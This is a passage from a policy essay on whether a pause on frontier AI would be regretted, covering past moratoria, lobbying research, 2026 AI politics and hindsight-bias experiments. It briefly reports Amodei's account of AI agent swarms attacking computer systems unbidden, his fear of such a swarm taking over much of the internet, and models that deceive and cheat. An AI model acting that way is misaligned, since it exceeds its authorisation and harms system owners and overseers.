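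When a reader asked for examples, Hanson called nuclear energy the classic one. Another reader replied that the United States has 94 operating reactors, China 63 and France 57. Hanson answered that the potential had been vastly larger. The reader then pointed out that most technologies, including trains and antibiotics, could also have spread much faster. If "blocked" only means "slower than it could have been", the word applies to almost every technology.

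Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because several bodies have waited and then allowed a change:

- The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence of safety came in.
- The US government lifted its first pause on virus research after a review lasting three years.
- In November 2013 the FDA told the company 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA. From 2015 it let the reports back on to the market a few at a time.
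- Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and wrote a review into the law. After the review, parliament allowed researchers to clone embryos for research from 2006, but kept the ban on cloning people.

The histories of European crops and German reactors support Hanson better, and the FDA took about three decades to allow trials of strep A vaccines again. So "typically" is not established either way. The difference between the two groups may again be whether the people who lost by a restriction could press for its end, and AI developers certainly would. Hanson is also right that no committee has ever held this power over the whole world.

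Hanson adds that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. How much they would learn depends on what the pause covers. The 1974 pause allowed most genetic research to continue, and a ban on training larger models would still let researchers study existing ones. One of Barnett's commenters similarly compared a moratorium on dangerous AI to a ban on nuclear tests that allows laboratory research.

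### Living with a long pause

Barnett's case against a long pause does not rest only on what people would miss. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to train powerful AI, so a ban has to become stricter just to keep working. Barnett imagines an international ban that raises the price of hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its former level. The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. Undoing the rise would take:

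log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 halvings, or roughly 7 to 10 years

Better methods would shorten the delay from a ban. Barnett cites a highly uncertain estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. If that rate held during a ban and hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, developers would be back where they started in about two years. Barnett concludes that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

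If a ban needs ever harsher enforcement, governments have to keep choosing it, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a pause would last by default. A commenter argued that states would almost certainly end the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so nobody should call such a government extremely unlikely.

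Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies for AI Impacts, rejects the idea that disaster is the only alternative to building advanced AI. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023) gives the example of nuclear power, which stalled in the United States from 1978 until 2023. Economic growth was probably somewhat slower as a result, but other industries went on inventing things. Somebody told in 1978 that the stall was coming might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state to cause it. Human cloning and geoengineering also stalled without a world government to stop them.

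Heninger also expects a ban to slow the improvement in methods that Barnett's calculation depends on, because money and talented people would move to other fields. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear abroad. A commenter objected that AI pays off much faster than nuclear power. A company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to support strict rules.

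The historical evidence covers pauses of about 50 years. Heninger thinks it is useful for judging a pause of 100 years and much less useful for one of 1,000. It is good evidence against predictions of collapse, but not against the complaint that people would be poorer or die sooner than they needed to, since a society can get by comfortably without knowing what it has missed.

That ignorance would be greater if the pause were global. A reader of Hanson's blog observed that the evidence on losses from blocking change comes from particular regions, which can be compared, imperfectly, with regions that carried on. Farmers in the Americas planted GM crops, so we can estimate what Europe lost by refusing them. During a worldwide pause on AI, no country would have gone ahead, so we could not make that comparison.

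Regional cases are a poor guide to the harm a global pause would do, and it is not clear whether they overstate or understate it. With nobody to envy, people might regret a global pause less even if it did more harm, and there would be less pressure to correct a mistake. A regional ban also does less harm to those who live under it, because they can import the products of the banned technology, as European livestock farmers do with GM soya. But some of the damage in Hanson's regional cases may have come from falling behind rivals, which a pause that bound everyone would not cause.

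### Forgotten technologies and famous mistakes

Any argument from these histories depends on which cases people remember. Maas points out that technologies nobody built tend to end up as footnotes. When people do remember them, they often assume that the technologies would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build them if there had been any chance of success. Weapons that governments failed to control are much easier to recall, so restraint looks rarer than it was.

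This does not show whether the forgotten restrictions were wise. Each could have been a mistake that nobody noticed or a good decision that nobody got credit for, depending on whether the abandoned technology would have been valuable or harmful.

A reader of Hanson's blog described another distortion. When opponents of a change are right, they often win, and the change never happens. The changes that went ahead are therefore disproportionately those whose critics were wrong, so a survey of them makes critics seem wrong more often than they are.

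Vivid cases also get cited more than dull ones. Suppose that 40 out of 100 restrictions were mistakes, and that writers cite each mistake twice as often as each restriction that was justified. If m is the true share of mistakes and k is how many times as often writers cite them, then:

share of citations = (m × k) / (m × k + 1 − m) = (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) = 57 per cent

Suppose 40 of 100 restrictions were mistakes. If opponents of limits cite the mistakes much more often than the justified cases, a reader who counts examples will wrongly conclude that most restrictions were mistakes. If supporters instead cite the justified cases twice as often as the mistakes, mistakes make up only 40 of 160 citations, or 25 per cent. Both sides could be quoting accurately from the same hundred cases. Accidents and abuses also skew the record. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still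 cite Fukushima as a reason for caution, and that opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated.

Even if people remembered past cases better, they would still have to choose which ones to compare with AI. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive, chooses technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as printing and electricity, and finds that nobody held them back for good. Harrison prefers technologies that big companies or rival states were pushing and that people resisted for fear of catastrophe, and finds that the resistance succeeded in several cases. Harrison adds that "for good" is a demanding test. The Ottoman Empire did without Turkish-language printing until the 1720s, and a far shorter delay could matter a great deal for AI.

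Testing the claim about elite lobbying requires an even narrower set of cases, in which a small group obtained restrictions by persuading officials or colleagues directly. The biologists' letter of 1974 and Meselson's campaign against germ weapons fit best, and few people now regret either. But two good outcomes are weak evidence, because even if half of all such restrictions were mistakes, two picked at random would both turn out well one time in four. These two are also famous partly because they went well.

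Researchers can avoid hand-picking cases by sampling them at random. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compared how cautious the two were, a question that people had usually argued with favourite examples such as GM crops. According to Fabry and Garbasso (2014), the researchers drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 and scored how early and how strictly each side had regulated them over 35 years. They found the two sides very similar. The study did not assess which regulations were mistakes, but someone could sample restrictions in the same way, find out who had lobbied for each one, and only then judge how it had turned out.

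## Lobbying, money and public opinion

No one has yet shown, by counting cases, whether restrictions won by small groups turn out worse than other restrictions. People who call the campaign for limits on AI "elite" usually object either that a small group might obtain a rule most people do not want or that it might shape the rule for its own benefit. Political scientists and economists have studied both possibilities, mostly in the United States.

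### Whose wishes predict policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal they estimated the opinions of people with middling incomes and of people at the 90th percentile, and they scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. With every predictor scaled from 0 to 1, their result was:

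chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × average citizens + 0.76 × affluent citizens + 0.56 × interest groups

The figure for average citizens was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Later work weakened this finding, which commentators often cite as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (the correlation between their opinions was 0.78), so a statistical model cannot easily separate the influence of one group from that of the other. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to show that the method could greatly understate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 proposals on which majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way on 53 per cent of them.

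The affluent people in this study are also a poor match for elites who lobby. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which is not enough to buy access to a senator. The interest groups are a closer match. When five of them strongly opposed a change and none supported it, the chance of adoption was 16 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when the groups were strongly in favour. That gap overstates their influence if groups tend to back changes that were likely to be adopted anyway.

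Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues over four years for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They found the issues by asking Washington lobbyists what they were working on, so the sample included dull and hopeless campaigns as well as famous ones. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in success. One reason is that rich interests have usually already shaped existing policy, so they spend much of their money defending it.

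Both studies found that the status quo has a large advantage. Even proposals that four in five affluent Americans supported became policy only 45 per cent of the time. This advantage now works against limits on AI, because no federal law restricts the training of frontier models. Once Congress passed a limit, the same advantage would protect it, whether or not it was working.

### When campaigners and companies want the same rule

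The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as licensing rules that keep out new competitors. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. A few companies can share a large gain from a rule, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to make organising against it worthwhile.

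Bruce Yandle, another economist, described in 1983 how such rules gain respectable supporters. Laws that close liquor shops on Sundays please Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell the most when the shops are shut. The Baptists supply the moral argument, and the bootleggers have a reason to pay for the campaign. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs and fossil-fuel companies' funding of opponents of nuclear power both fit this pattern. The limits on CFCs did a great deal of good, whereas blocking reactors often meant burning more coal, so the presence of a bootlegger in the coalition does not show whether a rule is wise.

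In AI, capture would most likely work through fixed costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), so the rule would take 0.03 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose 20 per cent. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

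### Money on both sides in 2026

AI companies' spending on lobbyists grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a watchdog's review of official disclosures. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology firm, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These sums cover all of each company's lobbying, including Anthropic's lobbying for some limits, so they do not measure opposition to regulation.

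Much more money went into elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't have to name their donors (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

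The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races in November also lost. The two networks had spent $79 million on 68 seats, about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts as outside spending on all House and Senate races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, roughly as Baumgartner and Berry would have predicted.

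The Bores race shows that some of the money is on the side of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that favours regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The safety movement also has rich patrons. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It gave about $15 million to small AI policy organisations in 2024, according to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025). In 2023 it gave $10.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together averaged about $9 million a year on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose, since the grants also pay for research and training, but both the campaign for limits and its opponents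 plainly have the money and access that the word "elite" implies.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 one of the richest AI companies asked for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

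The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

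Altman wrote that he agreed, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, so the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

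Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask Congress for rules, but object to rivals agreeing among themselves. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

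The distinction in the lawsuit follows American law, which since a 1961 Supreme Court decision has generally let competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want a common limit a strong reason to seek it from officials, and this explains some of the elite lobbying in this case.

President Trump's position on limiting AI changed repeatedly. He first dismissed efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why companies would want rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He then announced a task force, and AI executives signed a White House accord that recommended steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any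 form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, but any bill they pass needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) that the government could then stop a company's training run as well as a model's release. It would act when a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards, and would not have to cap computing power. Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

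Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. The waiting periods would then add at most:

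6 × 14 = 84 days

Amodei proposes a law that would delay each model by 60 to 90 days, as Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Over six generations, that adds up to 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two he wants to gain. His company's own promise is far too small to gain that much time, although the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

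### Do the companies want protection from competitors?

Critics on the right and the left think the companies are bootleggers. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), Carney writes that the companies don't need to capture the regulations because they created them. The summary of Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

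Karpf makes a stronger point than the usual one about fixed costs. Limiting the pace of progress tends to favor whoever is ahead, because it preserves the existing order. Zuckerberg's opposition is consistent with that, since Meta was trying to catch up. A joint slowdown would also let every participant spend less on the race, whether or not the danger is real, much as members of a cartel gain by agreeing to produce less.

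Amodei answers that Anthropic has asked for regulation since 2023, has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and has applied the new measures to itself before anyone else. The last claim is easy to check. A company that only wanted to hinder its rivals would not delay its own next model while they continued work on theirs. A leader also has a reason to resist the speed limit, because if AI that improves AI gives the front-runner a growing advantage, the front-runner would lose the most from a waiting period.

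The draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress before the second essay, which leaked in October, is less flattering to the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, said that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that some ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it will settle for.

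The charge of protectionism fits this draft badly. Rules meant to keep out competitors would be expensive and hard to meet, but these were light and would have protected all developers, including Anthropic's rivals, from stricter rules. The risk in letting companies write the rules may be that the limits are too weak. People would then regret having missed a danger, which is the opposite of the regret that critics of elite lobbying usually predict. By late November Amodei was asking for federal rules that states could exceed in most areas, and for power to stop a model without waiting for an emergency.

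### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Ben Landau-Taylor expects a different kind of regret. In this account, people who fear superintelligence have already hastened it by lobbying and will do so again. They first convinced technology founders that such a system was possible and would be enormously powerful, and some founders set out to build it. Now they are telling governments the same thing. Landau-Taylor argues that governments respond to powerful new technologies by funding and organising military research, so Washington will take over the work instead of stopping it.

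The historical evidence for the first half is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the danger of AI, set up an institute. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met the company's founder at one of the institute's events. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety after a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing concern about safety. Until 2022, the leading laboratories recruited at effective altruist conferences. Landau-Taylor reports that some prominent campaigners now regret helping to launch these companies.

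It is harder to say how much this sped up AI. Google had a large research group before OpenAI existed, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Video games had already created a mass market for the chips used for AI. Somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, but Google was slow to release its own chatbots until competition from ChatGPT pushed it to. The warnings may well have brought the commercial race forward by some years, and they certainly influenced who is leading it.

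The prediction about governments has one strong precedent. In 1939 Leó Szilárd, the physicist who had urged secrecy about fission, drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American research that followed grew into the Manhattan Project, so elite lobbying by frightened scientists led to the weapon they feared. Landau-Taylor claims that the government has responded this way every time in the past hundred years. But Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is an exception, though it came after the United States had spent 25 years building them.

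So far the US government has not taken over frontier AI research. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, and compared it with the Manhattan Project. But his reasons were scientific progress and competition with other countries, and he later dismissed the campaigners' fears. An administration that wants to beat China has a motive to promote AI even if nobody lobbies it about extinction.

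Landau-Taylor also objects that delay is useless because American institutions are getting worse, and that advocates of a slowdown cannot explain why going slower would lead to more care. In his first essay, Amodei offers an explanation, which is that researchers can now study models that deceive and cheat, and outside evaluators can check the safeguards before a company moves on. This gives a slowdown a specific use, though it does not answer the complaint about institutions. Landau-Taylor's argument is strongest against campaigners who stress how powerful AI will be without offering officials a workable limit.

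### What people tell pollsters

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The pollster usually surveys a little over 1,000 adults from a randomly recruited national panel, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

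People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban anything. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between rules and speed. Eighty per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults later that year, 64 per cent said superintelligence should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of answer options may have biased the result.

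Poll wording matters a good deal. In April 2023 YouGov told more than 20,000 Americans that over a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69 per cent supported one. Soon afterwards the research group Rethink Priorities gave 2,444 people arguments on both sides, and 51 per cent supported a pause, still twice the 25 per cent who opposed it. A campaign against a particular bill could probably reduce support further.

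Ballot results are consistent with the polls. Stan reports that in November 2026 Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many voters were concerned about electricity bills and noise rather than superintelligence, so they might not support a limit on training. Still, on present evidence, a limit on frontier AI would match public opinion, and the lobbyists who seek limits are closer to that opinion than the officials who resist them.

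The complaint that elites impose unpopular rules is therefore weak here, though a narrower one still applies. The public can say that it wants AI to slow down, but a few people in Washington will decide details that can't be settled by polling, such as which models a law covers, who tests them and when the limit ends. Moratoriums have often gone wrong on such details.

### Popular restrictions and later regret

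The growth of American nuclear power slowed while most people still wanted more plants. In a 1975 Harris poll, 63 per cent favoured building more and 19 per cent opposed it. The following year, voters in seven states rejected proposals to restrict nuclear plants. Californians rejected theirs by two to one, but days before the vote their legislature had passed a milder law that barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. That law is still in force, and it is a better example than Germany of a restriction that politicians adopted without majority public support, although they passed it partly to keep the stricter proposal from succeeding.

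In 2011, Germany's parliament approved the nuclear closures by 513 votes to 79. The decision had a mass movement behind it, and polls after Fukushima showed a majority for leaving nuclear power. By the time the last reactors closed in April 2023, energy had become expensive, and the broadcaster ARD's regular poll of about 1,200 voters found that 59 per cent thought the decision wrong and 34 per cent thought it right.

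Public opinion on GM crops has been different. Support for them fell sharply in the late 1990s as governments stopped approvals, and in a 2010 survey for the European Commission, opponents of GM food still outnumbered supporters by about three to one. European shoppers did not notice any loss from the restriction, whereas Germans can see what they pay for electricity on their bills. Public opposition to GM food kept the restriction in place, but that does not mean the restriction was right.

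Prohibition is the most extreme American case, though it restricted alcohol rather than a technology. Forty-six of the 48 states eventually ratified the constitutional amendment behind it, yet the country repealed it in 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, combined popular support in the churches with some of the most skilful lobbying of its time.

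By contrast, ordinary voters had little to do with the biologists' pause of 1974 or Nixon's ban on toxin weapons, and both are still well regarded.

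## Experiments on hindsight and on reasoning by analogy

The German voters who in 2023 called the nuclear exit a mistake knew what had since happened to energy prices, which parliament could not have known in 2011. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments. They have also tested how easily a resemblance to a past event changes what people recommend. The argument about limits on AI applies verdicts reached in hindsight to a new case by analogy, so both kinds of experiment are relevant to it.

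### How a known result comes to look likely

Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic tests in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted his report as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Groups of about 20 Israeli students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying how the war had ended, then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Each of these groups read a different ending, and only one ending was true.

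Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and students who were told an outcome rated it more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

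The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone reading about the failed cooling tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 could easily make the same error, seeing the tests as a plain warning if a meltdown had followed or as a technicality if decades had passed without one.

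Telling people to ignore the ending hardly helped. The effect was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know it. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, then tried to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

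Later researchers have found effects of very different sizes. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated, with 890 participants, the experiment in which people try to ignore an outcome they already know. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations, so about 73 per cent of people who know an outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, also records two failures, though their descriptions are so alike that they may come from a single study. A Brazilian sample of 431 people showed an effect of only 0.12. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues put the average at about 0.39, which is probably the safest figure to use.

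### Judging a decision by its result

Someone who knows the exact odds can still think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling people everything the decision-maker had known. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead.

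The decision was easy to defend. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, the man could expect:

0.92 × 15 years = 13.8 years with surgery, against 10 years without

Twenty students rated this and 14 other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's choice averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey compared 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in the result. The students rated the decision higher after a success in 44 per cent of the pairs, higher after a failure in 9 per cent, and equally in the rest. Many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect.

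Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided the memory problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, so even after a failure, people on average still called the decision correct. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had made the choice and 0.77 when the patient had. These are large effects for psychology, though they come from a single story.

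Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision lower when the operation failed. Everybody else was at least open to using the result, and this is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, complains that courts have no consistent way of deciding when to use it. Suppose half of all regulators are careful and half are careless, and that 10 per cent of careful decisions and 30 per cent of careless ones end badly. After a bad ending, the chance that the regulator was careless is:

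0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75 per cent

Raising the estimate from 50 to 75 per cent is sound reasoning, but it becomes a bias when the judge can already see from the regulator's files how careful the work was.

People can also learn about the danger itself from results. Decades of GM harvests are good evidence that the crops are safe to eat, and a government that ignores that evidence is making a mistake now. But the harvests are much weaker evidence that ministers were careless in 1999, because most of them came later.

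In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people rated the thinking behind a gamble more highly when the option the gambler had turned down did badly. If the same holds for policy, people will judge regional restrictions more harshly than global ones, because they can see how the rejected option worked out elsewhere.

Few researchers have studied how people judge real decisions in hindsight. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the International Olympic Committee's decision, seven years earlier, to choose London as host city. People who thought the Games had gone well also thought better of the choice, with a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. Part of this may be because people who like London approve of both. People who thought a good result had been foreseeable also rated the choice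 higher, regardless of how well they thought the Games had gone, so hindsight bias and outcome bias can add to each other.

### The drawbridge in Duluth

In the experiment closest to a dispute over regulation, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides. In one version, a committee in Duluth was deciding whether to hire a winter operator who could raise a new drawbridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. In the other, the city had decided against hiring one, the river had flooded a bakery, and the owner was suing.

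Both groups heard the same six witnesses and had to apply the same rule, which American courts use to define negligence. A precaution is reasonable when:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the city should have hired one if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. Of the students deciding before the flood, 24 per cent wanted to hire the operator, while 57 per cent of those judging after it held the city liable for not hiring one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently, but 56 per cent still found against the city. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier attempts to reduce the bias had worked better when people had to write down reasons for other outcomes.

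Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the 24 per cent could be the distorted figure rather than the 57 per cent, since people may underestimate a danger that has never materialised. A trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a committee meeting doesn't.

### Accidents and quiet years

Hindsight makes earlier precautions look too weak after an accident and excessive after a quiet period. The drawbridge experiment tests only the first effect, because no group heard that the winter had passed without a flood. The evidence for the second comes from Fischhoff's work. People in his studies judged any ending more likely once they were told it had happened, and they remembered giving lower probabilities to events that had not happened than they actually had.

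As a rough illustration, suppose the true chance of a $1 million flood is 5 per cent a year, so that a precaution is worth up to $50,000. If a flood doubles the odds people assign in hindsight, the chance seems to have been 9.5 per cent and the precaution worth $95,000. If a quiet year halves the odds, the chance seems to have been 2.6 per cent and the precaution worth $26,000. Two honest reviewers, one looking back after a flood and the other after a quiet year, could therefore differ almost fourfold on what the same precaution was worth. The example applies Fischhoff's average well beyond the events he studied, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

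Years without a disaster are also evidence about the risk, but they are weak evidence when disasters are rare. A town with a 5 per cent chance of a flood each year has about a one in five chance of going 30 years without one.

In the nuclear case, both effects can act on the same people. The Fukushima disaster made German reactors look more dangerous than they had a week earlier, although they had not changed. Twelve years later, no German reactor had melted down, fuel was expensive, and the closures looked reckless. Watson's scorn for the 1974 pause in genetic research also grew as the feared organisms failed to appear. A limit on AI followed by uneventful years would probably attract the same scorn, whether the danger had been imaginary or the limit had prevented it.

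We can't tell from these experiments how much of the German regret is bias. Participants spent minutes on a short story with one clear result, whereas Germans had 12 years to learn about coal smoke, gas supplies and the climate. Some of the information that changed their minds was good reason to change them. Politicians and campaigners also spent those years telling them what to conclude.

### Borrowed lessons from past wars

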